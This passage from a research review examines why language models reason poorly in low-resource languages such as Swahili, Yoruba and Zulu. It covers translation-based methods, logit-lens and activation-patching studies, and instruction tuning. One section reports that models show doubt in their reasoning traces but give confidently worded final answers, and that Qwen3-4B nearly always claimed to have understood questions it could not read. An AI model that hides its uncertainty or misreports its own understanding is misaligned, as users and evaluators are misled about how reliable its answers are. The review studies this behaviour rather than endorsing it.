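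Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion without supplying any translations. They collected the wrong answers that four models gave on Polymath-Low in ten languages, this time including Yoruba and Zulu, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each response rested on a serious misunderstanding of the question. GPT-5.5 found such a misunderstanding in 358 of Qwen3-4B's 433 wrong answers (83%), and in 59 of 142 (42%) for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Misreading appears to account for a smaller share of wrong answers in stronger models, though it is still common.

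Kang and colleagues also had five models translate general sentences from each language into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the results. The grades had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's maths accuracy in the same language, measured as a fraction of its accuracy in its best language. This correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions, because more training text in a language should improve both translation and everything else the model does in that language.

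### What a supplied translation leaves open

A mathematician who knows no Swahili would, like Qwen3-4B, fail a problem written in Swahili but solve it once someone translated it. The results therefore show that the model's difficulty is in understanding the prompt. But like any gain from a reference translation, they don't show whether the model could have overcome that difficulty alone.

There is some reason to doubt that it could. In the 2023 experiment on self-translation, direct prompting gave the model no chance to translate before answering, at least on the multiple-choice tests. But a reasoning model often starts its trace by translating the question, so prompting it directly already includes something close to self-translation. In the examples above, the errors arose in that translation.

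### Translating only the misread questions

If misreading leaves signs, a system could look for them and translate only when needed. Kang and colleagues built such a system, called Selective Translation. They counted a question as misread if the model got it wrong on its own but right when given the reference translation. They then trained a small neural network to predict misreadings from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning trace. When the network detected one, the model started again with a GPT-4.1 translation of the question at the start of its new reasoning trace.

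On Polymath-Low, this raised Qwen3-4B's average over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating about 20% of the questions. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. Most of the untranslated questions were in languages the model knows better, and the system still translated 86% of the Swahili questions. The gain was smaller on the science and maths questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test, where the average rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, compared with 76.5% when every question was translated.

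The detector also shows that the model carries some information about whether it has misread a question. The small network reached 85.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on misread and understood questions. A simple measure of how confidently the model predicted the tokens of its own trace reached 77.8%.

Asking the model was much less useful. At the end of its trace, Qwen3-4B had to state whether it was fully confident that it had understood the prompt, and its replies scored 61.6%. Random guesses based only on how often the model misreads each language scored 66.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, the model's replies scored 50.7%, about the same as a coin toss, while the network scored 75.4%.

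The signs also appear early. With a detector that read only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, Selective Translation still reached 87.6%. There is much less evidence of misreading before the trace begins. How improbable the model found the question's text, a rough measure of unfamiliarity, predicted misreading no better than the random guesses did. This counts slightly against the thin exposure explanation, but a question can consist almost entirely of familiar words and still depend on one the model doesn't know.

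### Doubt in the trace and confidence in the answer

Kang and Kim took the answers that GPT-5.5 had classed as misreadings and used another model to check them for explicit doubt about what the question meant. They found that such doubt often appears in the reasoning trace but is followed by a confident final response. Users normally see only the final response, so they would miss this doubt.

One of their examples is a Swahili problem about two sisters driving home with 7 adopted kittens. One of the family's cats has just had three times that many kittens, and the other has had 12, which makes 40 in all. gpt-oss-20b's trace includes guesses that the words for driving home meant that someone ran a home for stray cats, and that the 7 animals were adult cats. The model then tripled 12 instead of 7 and answered 55. Its final response sets out the sum with no sign of this uncertainty, so an evaluator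 who saw only that response could easily attribute the error to careless maths.

Kang and Kim also tried telling Qwen3-4B to report, after each answer, whether it had understood the question. If it reported a problem, they reran the question with a translation. On Polymath-Low, the model got 5.1% right in Yoruba and 4.5% in Zulu, slightly worse than without the instruction. Translating every question gave 78.4% and 88.5%. The model must therefore have reported, nearly every time, that it had understood questions in two languages it could hardly read.

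### Training a model to ask for a translation

Kang and Kim then developed LUAR, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to call a translator from within its reasoning trace when it is uncertain.

The training needs a label for each question that marks whether a translation would help. To get one, the researchers had the model attempt the question four times directly and four times with a reference translation. If $d_{\text{acc}}$ and $t_{\text{acc}}$ are the fractions it got right each way, the label is

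$$u(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{\text{acc}}(q) \ge d_{\text{acc}}(q) + 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So the translated prompt has to succeed in at least two more of the four attempts than the original. This is a practical test of whether the model can read the question well enough, though it is noisy with only four attempts.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions of both kinds, so that it learned how to call the translator. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each answer earned a reward:

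$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{right, translator called, } u(q) = 1 \\ 1 & \text{right, translator not called} \\ 0.9 & \text{right, translator called, } u(q) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

The reward depends far more on getting the answer right than on the decision to translate, which changes it by only 0.1, but that small adjustment still had a clear effect. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the model called the translator more and more often as training went on, and when they put a fixed penalty on every call, it called the translator too rarely.

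The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, and GPT-4.1 did the translations in the final tests. On Polymath-Low, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 89.6% in Swahili. It also rose in two languages that weren't in the training questions, from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba and from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu. Across four test sets and ten languages, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 54.4% when 20% of the questions were translated, and to 55.4% when all of them were.

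The Yoruba and Zulu results on Polymath-Low probably overstate how much the method helps. GPT-4.1 had translated those questions from English, so translating them back should have been unusually easy for it. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, where people had reviewed the translations, accuracy in Zulu still rose from 41.0% to 65.2%, but accuracy in Yoruba rose only from 42.3% to 46.7%. Part of the average gain also doesn't come from translation. On the hardest maths problems, accuracy in English rose from 23.2% to 30.9%, presumably because of the extra training. With the larger Qwen3-8B, Selective Translation did better than LUAR on two of the four test sets, including Polymath-Low.

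It's also unclear how far the model learned to recognise when it has misread a question, rather than which languages it reads badly. Kang and Kim compared questions that the original model consistently solved directly with questions that it consistently solved only with a translation. In Yoruba, the trained model called the translator for 23% of the first group and 61% of the second. In Zulu, the figures were 59% and 94%. So within those languages, its use of the translator does depend on the individual question. But it didn't call the translator for any of the 12 Thai or 13 Bengali questions that needed it. Whether it calls the translator seems to depend mostly on the language, and partly on the question in languages it reads badly.

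Two of the comparison methods, Q-Align and TAPO, come closer to showing whether the model already had the missing understanding. Both methods, which Kang and Kim adapted from earlier work, train the model to write its own English translation in the trace before solving the problem, so it uses no outside translator at test time. In Swahili, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 38.4% with Q-Align and 39.2% with TAPO, compared with 89.6% for LUAR, which had GPT-4.1's help. In Yoruba and Zulu, both methods lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Swahili rose only from 62.7% to 64.0% with Q-Align and fell with TAPO.

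Training with TAPO itself lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Arabic from 89.3% to 83.2%, so this isn't a clean test of self-translation. But the difference in Swahili is much larger, at about 50 points. For these small models, the outside translator seems to have mostly supplied knowledge of the language that they lacked, not knowledge that a better prompt would have brought out.

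## Internal representations and failures to write the answer

A model may understand a question and solve it, but then have to write the answer in a language it writes badly. In the maths tests by Kang and colleagues, difficulty writing the response explained only about 3% of the performance gap between Swahili and English, but the answers were numbers, which look the same in both languages. A task that requires a word or a paragraph in Swahili depends much more on how well the model writes the language.

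A model that writes a wrong answer may still have represented the right one internally, so researchers have looked for the right answer in the layers between the prompt and the output.

### Layers and the logit lens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step as

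$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation in that layer. It uses the vectors of all the tokens so far, so information from the rest of the prompt can reach the current position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix $U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

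$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h_i^{(\text{last})}\big)$$

The number of layers is part of a model's design. Llama 2 has 32 layers in its smallest version and 80 in its largest, and it runs through all of them once for each new token.

The vector keeps the same length throughout, so a researcher can apply $U$ early, say after layer 50 of 80. This method, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would favour if layer 50 were its last. It needs no extra training, but it assumes that the middle layers store information in roughly the same format as the final one. It misses anything in the vector that doesn't affect the scores for the next token. In its basic form it also reads only one token at a time, so a Swahili word that the tokenizer splits into four pieces can't show up whole, while its English equivalent often can.

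### Middle layers close to English

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One kind of prompt gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, to translate. The last layer correctly favoured 花, the Chinese for flower. Several middle layers favoured "flower", although the prompt contained no English. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the lens could read either version equally well.

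In the largest Llama 2 model, the lens showed probabilities spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary up to about layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the right word appeared, with the English version more likely than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese version became more likely. The same pattern appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word.

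Wendler and colleagues suggest that the vectors in Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. The vectors are not simply English words, since much of what they contain has no effect on the next token. On this account, the model does not first translate the text into an English sentence and then start processing again from that sentence.

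In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied longer text by having four larger models write 720 sentences each. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers before the model wrote the word itself. This happened often for nouns and verbs, but much less for prepositions, articles and similar words, at least in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words for water, lake and sun appeared first, but the English equivalents of *du* and *le* did not.

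Schut and colleagues also tested whether these English-like states affect the output. While the model was writing, they added steering vectors, each of which is the difference between the model's internal state on one topic and its state on others. Vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from French text at getting the model to write a French sentence about a given topic. This is better evidence than a logit lens reading because the intervention changed what the model wrote.

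The amount of English in the middle layers varies a lot between models. For Mandarin, Schut and colleagues found the English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which Cohere trained to support 23 languages. Other languages can also take English's place. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of LLM-jp trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Its middle layers favoured Japanese words over English ones when it had to produce Chinese, but favoured English when it had to produce French.

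In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) had three models translate English words into Chinese. The middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B favoured English, and those of a Llama 2 model with extra training in Chinese favoured Chinese. Aya-23-8B activated several languages, including Japanese, which was in neither the question nor the answer. English was still the strongest, though this is less surprising because the words to translate were English.

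All these language readings come from the logit lens, and other probes can give different readings. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (September 2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut compared the logit lens with two other probes on the same internal states. One was a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before reading out a word. The other was a geometric probe, which compares a state with typical states for text in each language. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two did.

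The logit lens may still be right. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may miss a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The geometric probe may pick up traces of the input language that play no part in choosing the next word. No one can observe an internal language directly, so the probes can't be checked against it. Bayazit and colleagues also found that instruction tuning changed the readings only a little.

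The steering results still suggest that English plays a special role in some models. But saying that a model "thinks in English" goes too far, and percentages from the logit lens depend partly on the lens.

### When the output language is settled

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoided some of these problems by changing the model's internal states and observing the output. They worked mainly with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and with sentences that exist in many languages. For each sentence, they found one translation direction that the model handled well (perhaps Hindi into English) and one that it handled badly (perhaps Kashmiri into Chinese). They then used activation patching, which meant copying the vector at the end of the good prompt into the same place in the bad one, one layer at a time.

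Copying the vector before layer 15 had almost no effect. Copying it at layer 16 switched most outputs to English when the good direction was into English. The effect was just as strong when the vector came from a different sentence or was an average over many sentences. So at that layer the vector carried something like an instruction to write in English, but no usable information about the particular sentence.

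The content appeared one layer later. This was clearest on reading-test questions that the model got wrong in one language and right in another. Using a vector from the same question in the language it got right, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Accuracy stayed around 26%, about the same as guessing, when the vector came from a different question.

Other languages with plenty of text and a Latin alphabet behaved like English and switched at about the same depth. Most other target languages could be switched only around layers 22 to 24, and less often. Copying a vector changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. The order of the stages was the same in two other models:

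| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content of the sentence | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

(The change was more gradual in Llama, so its layer numbers are less exact.)

The experiment changed the vector only at the end of the prompt. It shows when information becomes usable there, but the model may have computed the content earlier, at the positions of the words themselves. Still, if a model favours English in its middle layers and switches to Nynorsk or Ukrainian only near the last layer, it has few layers left to select the right words. Qian and Scherrer suggest that some failures in low-resource languages may come from how and when a model selects the language, as well as from missing knowledge.

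### The translation barrier

A model that has found the right concept by its middle layers may still give a wrong answer because it fails to translate that concept internally into the output language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that this failure causes much of models' poor writing in low-resource languages, and tried to measure it.

The researchers used single words because it's fairly easy to tell whether a layer represents the right one. They took 400 English words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect equivalents and synonyms in 36 languages. They then had two models, Aya-23-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, translate the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of the 36, for 108 language pairs. Llama-3.1-8B officially supports eight languages. The instruction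 was always in English.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the last ten layers and read out whole words, several tokens long if necessary. They counted the task as solved if any layer before the last gave a correct equivalent in any language except the source language. For a source word $x$, the translation loss is

$$TL(x) = \max_{i<L} M'(O_i) - M(O_L)$$

where $O_i$ is the text read from layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. $M'$ is 1 if that text is a correct equivalent in any permitted language, and $M$ is 1 only if the final output is correct in the target language. Otherwise they are 0. Dividing the total loss by the number of wrong final answers, $d_F$, gives the translation loss proportion, the share of failures that happened in internal translation:

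$$TLP = \frac{\sum_x TL(x)}{d_F}$$

Suppose a model has to translate 100 Spanish words into Marathi. For *gato*, a middle layer gives "cat" but the final output is the wrong Marathi word, so the loss is $1 - 0 = 1$. For *perro*, a middle layer gives "dog" and the final output is correct, so the loss is $1 - 1 = 0$. A word that no layer gets right also has a loss of 0. If the middle layers solve 80 words and the final output is correct for only 20 of those, the total loss is 60. The model gives 80 wrong answers in all, so the proportion due to this loss is $60/80$, or 75%. For the other 25%, the model didn't solve the task in any layer.

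In the real experiment, errors in internal translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. The highest share was 91.1%, for Llama translating Spanish into Marathi. Accuracy was fairly high in the middle layers even when the target language was Nepali, but much lower in the final answers. Llama did better in Indonesian, which isn't among its supported languages, presumably because its pretraining data contained enough Indonesian text.

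The source language made a large difference. The table gives averages over the 36 target languages, in per cent.

| Source language | Aya-23: solved before the last layer | Aya-23: failures due to internal translation | Llama-3.1: failures due to internal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Hindi | 76.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Telugu | 25.3 | 17.5 | 52.1 |

When the source word was in Telugu, Aya-23 usually failed before the translation step, even when the target was French. It apparently couldn't understand the word, much as the small reasoning models couldn't understand Swahili questions.

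English made up only 30.7% of the correct intermediate outputs in the middle layers of Aya-23 and 48.5% in those of Llama-3.1. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages.

The method probably exaggerates the share of failures due to translation. It gives the earlier layers several chances to be right, in dozens of languages, but gives the last layer only one chance in one language. A word copied from the Spanish input might also pass as correct Portuguese. Neither problem easily explains why the final answers were so much worse for low-resource targets, since the earlier layers had the same advantages whatever the target language.

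Solving the task and translating the answer into the target language aren't fully separate stages. When Aya-23 translated from Spanish, its middle layers solved the task 32.9 percentage points more often if the target was English than if it was Amharic. Even a perfect final translation step would therefore leave a gap between languages.

A larger model seems to reduce the barrier without removing it. When Bafna and colleagues tested four language pairs on Llama-3.1-70B, its middle layers did about as well as those of the 8B model, but more of its final answers were right. *Language Unalignability* (2026) cites a preliminary test of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 204 languages. Failures were about ten times as common when translating from English as when translating into it, but the test used only ten sentences per language and ran once.

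One possible reason is that models have no separate mechanism for each language pair. According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), a model might translate by reading abstract features from the source text and then writing from them in the target language. If so, a model that writes poor Marathi would also translate poorly into Marathi from any language.

### Writing failures in longer tasks

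Single-word tasks test vocabulary rigorously but measure almost no other ability well. In longer tasks, it helps to distinguish a model that can't write the requested language from one that writes in the wrong language.

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions in six languages, including English. When the whole prompt was in one language, the model got 51.8% right and responded in the intended language 45.2% of the time. With English instructions around the same questions, it got 60.5% right but used the intended language only 8.4% of the time. Retraining only the last few layers, 3% to 5% of the model's parameters, raised use of the intended language above 98% without lowering accuracy. The model could evidently write these languages well enough but didn't reliably do so, and which language it used depended largely on the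 last layers.

The evidence from maths is more mixed. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), researchers checked whether each solution took the right numbers from the problem, got the intermediate results right and reached the right final answer. Solutions in languages with more resources were more likely to succeed at every stage, and the effect grew from one stage to the next. A rise of one standard deviation in resource level multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4 for taking the right numbers, 1.6 for intermediate results and 2.2 for the final answer.

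This can still be consistent with the finding that misreading explains most of the gap in Swahili maths, because a model can take the right numbers from a problem and misunderstand it, as Qwen3-1.7B did with the candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour. Early errors also carry into later steps, so the gap would tend to grow even if most of it began with reading. Some of the gap at the last step may come from formatting, since models put the answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

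The translation pivot therefore avoids the translation barrier only if the model can answer in English. If the user needs the answer in Marathi, it has to be translated back, and a model that does its own translation meets the same difficulty at that step. The barrier also can't explain much of the gain on multiple-choice tests or maths problems, where the model hardly has to write in the language.

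### Why writing the translation down helps

If the middle layers already contain something close to English, writing out an English translation looks redundant. Yet self-translation often improves a model's answers.

Writing out a translation may help because the model processes the written text again from the first layer, whereas only later layers can use the conversion in the middle layers. Suppose a 32-layer model is asked in Swahili to name a country's capital. To produce the first token of the answer, it has 32 layers in which to combine the Swahili words, work out what the question asks, find the capital and turn it into a Swahili word. If working out the question takes 20 layers, only 12 are left for the rest. If the model first writes the question in English, those words enter at layer 1, and the search for the answer can use the full depth of the network.

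The best evidence that a model can run out of layers comes from English. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested models on two-step questions, such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where a model has to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. It found that models usually do the first step in the early layers and the second in later ones. The paper also examined cases in which a model could answer each step separately but not the two together. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to the first step appeared at layer 11.9 on average in those cases, and at layer 8.9 when the model got the full question right.

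If the model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that store facts about his marriage. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and put it back at an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one of the many pairs of layers they tried gave the right answer. This figure is generous, since a single success was enough to count a question. Still, the model already contained the facts it needed, and another pass through the same layers was often enough to produce the answer.

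Processing a prompt in an under-trained language may use up layers in the same way as the first step of a two-step question, but this is an inference that these experiments don't establish. A direct test would repeat the procedure with Swahili prompts. If the problem is that the model runs out of layers, moving a late vector back to an earlier layer should help even when the model writes no English.

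*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites work on looped transformers, which use the same layers repeatedly and can imitate several steps of written reasoning. This is indirect evidence that extra depth and written text can serve similar functions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models work out answers earlier and more reliably in high-resource languages, before writing the reasoning down. However, the right answer became more prominent through the layers in a similar way in every language. If unfamiliar languages used up many layers, we would expect the answer to emerge in noticeably later layers for those languages.

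A different explanation is that a request to translate activates mechanisms that work better than those activated by an ordinary question. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on simple facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish and English. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the correct word in the target language never did. When given the English answer and asked to translate it, the model was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the original questions.

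Those two numbers differ partly because the original questions also require the model to recall the fact. In a separate test on questions where the model had found the right English answer internally, it converted 39.6% of those answers into the right word, still well below 56.1%. Translating on request and converting an answer internally used the same late layers, but the activity in those layers was only partly similar.

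Lu and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when translating and its state when recalling a fact. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised successful conversions from 39.6% to 67.7%. The model got no extra layers and wrote no extra text, so a shortage of depth can't have caused all of these failures. Some occurred because the model wasn't using a better way to translate that it already had.

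In the remaining 78.3% of wrong answers, the correct English answer never ranked first in the middle layers. These errors also came partly from the model making poor use of abilities it had. A word for the kind of fact requested, such as "religion", ranked first in layer 16 in 43.3% of cases with English prompts and 32.7% with prompts in the other languages. Putting five solved examples in the prompt brought the other languages closer to English. The researchers extracted a second vector from such examples, and using both vectors together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

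These languages all have plenty of training text, and the model is small, so the same vectors might help less in Yoruba. But this is some of the clearest evidence of unused ability, because the vectors came from the model's own activity on other prompts and added no outside translation of the question.

Both explanations could be true. Writing out a translation gives the model more passes through its layers and turns an implicit conversion into an explicit task that the model has practised. The same may apply when the model reasons in English about an untranslated question, because it also writes English words and then processes them from the first layer. Reasoning in English this way helped Qwen2.5 14B more than translating the question did.

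### Separate processing for each language

If models often convert text only partway into something like English internally, that would explain part of the puzzle. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that models perform worse in other languages because they process those languages too separately from English.

One study tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions, and used the logit lens to compare the probability of each answer in the prompt's language and in English. The middle layers of the smaller models mostly favoured English, while the larger models favoured the prompt's language more. In most of the comparisons, languages whose internal states were further from English also had lower accuracy and fewer correct answers in common with other languages. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B,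 the internal states for Yoruba were among the last to move towards those for the other languages, and they remained partly separate.

This would explain why translating the prompt into English helps. Knowledge that the model learned in English may be hard to reach from a question in Yoruba, and easier to reach once the question is in English. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a prompt's language affects how easily the model can use the mechanisms it already has for a task.

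The correlations alone are weak support because they depend on the logit lens, which may overstate the probability of a word that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, since the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The interventions are more convincing. When Lim and colleagues added a vector that pushed the internal state towards English, the smaller models became more accurate, and pushing it away from English made them less accurate.

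Larger models benefited much less. For Qwen2.5 32B, the push towards English sometimes made answers more consistent between languages while lowering accuracy. Lim and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to store and retrieve knowledge in each language separately, so it loses less by working outside the shared space. Another possibility is that a single vector is too crude for a large model.

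If larger models do rely more on separate processing, translating the prompt into English could also cut them off from something useful. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. The researchers call such models "locally monolingual" because the input language appears to shape their internal processing as well as their output.

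## Weak training on instructions outside English

A model might read and write Swahili well enough and still answer Swahili questions badly, because it learned to respond to requests almost entirely from English examples. On this hypothesis, post-training teaches the model to answer a request instead of continuing the text, keep to the format, and work through the steps. If features of English requests trigger this behavior, a Swahili request may trigger it only weakly, and the model would then act more like the base model. Translation would help by making the prompt look like the requests used in post-training, even if the model had understood the original perfectly.

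This explanation leads to testable predictions. A model that saw only English examples in post-training should follow instructions poorly in other languages. If weak instruction training were the whole cause, base models should gain nothing from self-translation, since they have no instruction training in any language. Changing only the language of the instruction should change the score, and English instructions should score highest. Post-training should also widen the gap between English and the languages mostly missing from its examples.

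### The InstructGPT puzzle

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although very few of its training examples contained such instructions. Jan Leike, who worked on the model, later wrote that the team still didn't know why, and that he wished someone would work it out.

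Some people saw little to explain, because they considered following instructions to be the same task in any language, so a model that learns it in English should also be able to do it in Chinese. But changing the language replaces every word of the request, and a model presumably couldn't follow instructions in a code it had never seen. The reply was that InstructGPT had already learned German in pretraining. Once a model can respond competently in German, its ability to follow German instructions may need no separate explanation.

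The researcher Quintin Pope suggested that the model may have language-neutral circuits, parts of the network that handle a concept the same way in any language, and that training with human feedback mostly changes those. The parts specific to German would still translate into and out of the shared circuits as before, so the new behaviour would carry over to German without separate training.

This was a guess, and another reply asked whether anyone had shown that such training mainly changes abstract circuits. The guess fits later evidence that middle layers hold much of a sentence's content in a form that many languages share. It also implies that a shortage of Swahili instructions does little harm in itself. A model that converts Swahili badly into the shared form will do badly however many instructions it was trained on.

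A model trained on English examples could learn to follow instructions in English but still respond to instructions in other languages as it did before the training. English examples alone can't rule this out, so researchers had to test what models learn from them.

### How many examples a model needs

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took 4,640 English requests with good responses and machine-translated them into 11 other languages, including Swahili. They then trained a separate copy of PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on a lot of multilingual text, on each language. In each language, a larger PaLM 2 model compared the copies' responses with those of the copy trained only on that language, and a score of 50 meant doing equally well. The copy trained only on Hindi instructions had the lowest average score, but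 it still scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

The researchers then replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in the other 11 languages, or about four per language. Scores in those languages rose substantially. When they repeated this with only five added languages, scores also rose in the six languages that had no examples. So few examples can't teach a model much of a language, especially one they don't include. The model seems to have learned from them to apply what it had learned in English to other languages.

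These scores are relative, however. A Swahili score of 50 means that a model did as well as one trained on thousands of Swahili instructions, but both models could still be poor.

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) ran a similar test on Llama 2, which was pretrained on far less text in other languages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of Llama 2's responses to 300 varied requests. Adding one language greatly improved responses in languages with a fair amount of pretraining text, and the gains levelled off at about three languages. The model did about as well in languages that weren't in the conversations as in those that were.

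Llama 2 had probably seen very little Greek, Hindi or Icelandic in pretraining, and its responses in these languages stayed poor whatever the mix of instructions. They looked convincing at first and passed an automatic check for the right language, but most were nonsense.

Even in the better-covered languages, some of the improvement probably came only from the model answering in the right language more often. The researchers gave the lowest grade to any response in the wrong language, and models trained only on English examples often make this mistake. Multilingual examples mattered less on structured tests such as classification, where the model writes very little. This counts against the hypothesis, because self-translation also helps on multiple-choice tests, which require little writing too.

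In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) looked more closely at what goes wrong after English-only training. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 15,000 English examples, then trained another copy on the same examples plus translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers graded responses to 30 requests in each language on a scale of 0 to 2. In the table, "other" is the average for French, Portuguese and Russian.

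| Training examples | Language of request | Helpfulness | Right language | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 1.77 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| English only | Other | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| English and translations | English | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| English and translations | Other | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

The translated examples made the model use the right language a little more often, but they didn't make it more accurate or more helpful. If it had lacked only practice with French, Portuguese and Russian requests, those examples should have closed part of the gap. (Thirty requests is a small sample, so the drops in the last row could be partly chance. GPT-3.5 graded a larger set of 113, and its grades moved in the same direction.)

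When requests included further conditions, such as a length, a style or a format, the English-trained model met these conditions 62% of the time in English and 65% in Russian. It was less helpful in Russian overall, so it seems to have recognised the instructions well enough but given worse answers.

Still, a model can partly learn to follow instructions only in English. When Chirkova and Nikoulina used 1,000 English examples instead of 15,000, helpfulness fell to 1.60 in English but to 0.94 in the other languages, and the model often answered in the wrong language. Setting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too high also made it overfit to English. So whether instruction following carries over to French, for example, depends on details of post-training that have nothing to do with how well the model knows French.

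More recently, Dhaliwal and colleagues found similar results in 220 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using maths problems and requests to call software tools. English-only training was usually not the best choice, since adding even one other language improved results in English as well as in other languages. Adding more languages helped low-resource languages in particular, while results in high-resource languages levelled off. The benefit often extended to languages absent from the training data, but was limited for low-resource languages that differ greatly in structure from the training languages.

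Baiamonte and colleagues fine-tuned nine models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on their examples in five European languages. The resulting models were competitive with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, and clearly better on safety tests. The advantage may be clearer on safety because models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training, whereas much of their factual and mathematical knowledge comes from pretraining. If so, weak instruction training could affect safety behaviour more than it affects scores on the maths and knowledge tests that researchers usually use to measure the gain from translation.

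### Gains in base models

All seven main models in the 2023 self-translation experiment were base models, yet they gained on average from translation, contrary to the prediction that base models would not. The gain must therefore have at least one other cause, even if weak instruction training outside English adds to it in later models.

A looser version of the hypothesis could still hold. Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, mostly in English, so a base model may also learn to answer questions better in English. But the cause would then be a shortage of Swahili in pretraining, which more Swahili examples in post-training wouldn't necessarily fix.

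With one answer per question, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that Elhady and colleagues tested gained no more from self-translation than the LLaMA base models had. If English-heavy instruction tuning were another major reason translation helps, the tuned models should have gained noticeably more. This comparison is rough because the models and tests were different. A better test would compare the gains from self-translation in the same model before and after post-training.

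### Changing only the language of the instruction

Most prompts contain an instruction and some material to apply it to, such as a passage and a question about it. Researchers can therefore translate only the instruction. In tests of this kind, ChatGPT on XNLI and Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions both did better with English instructions.

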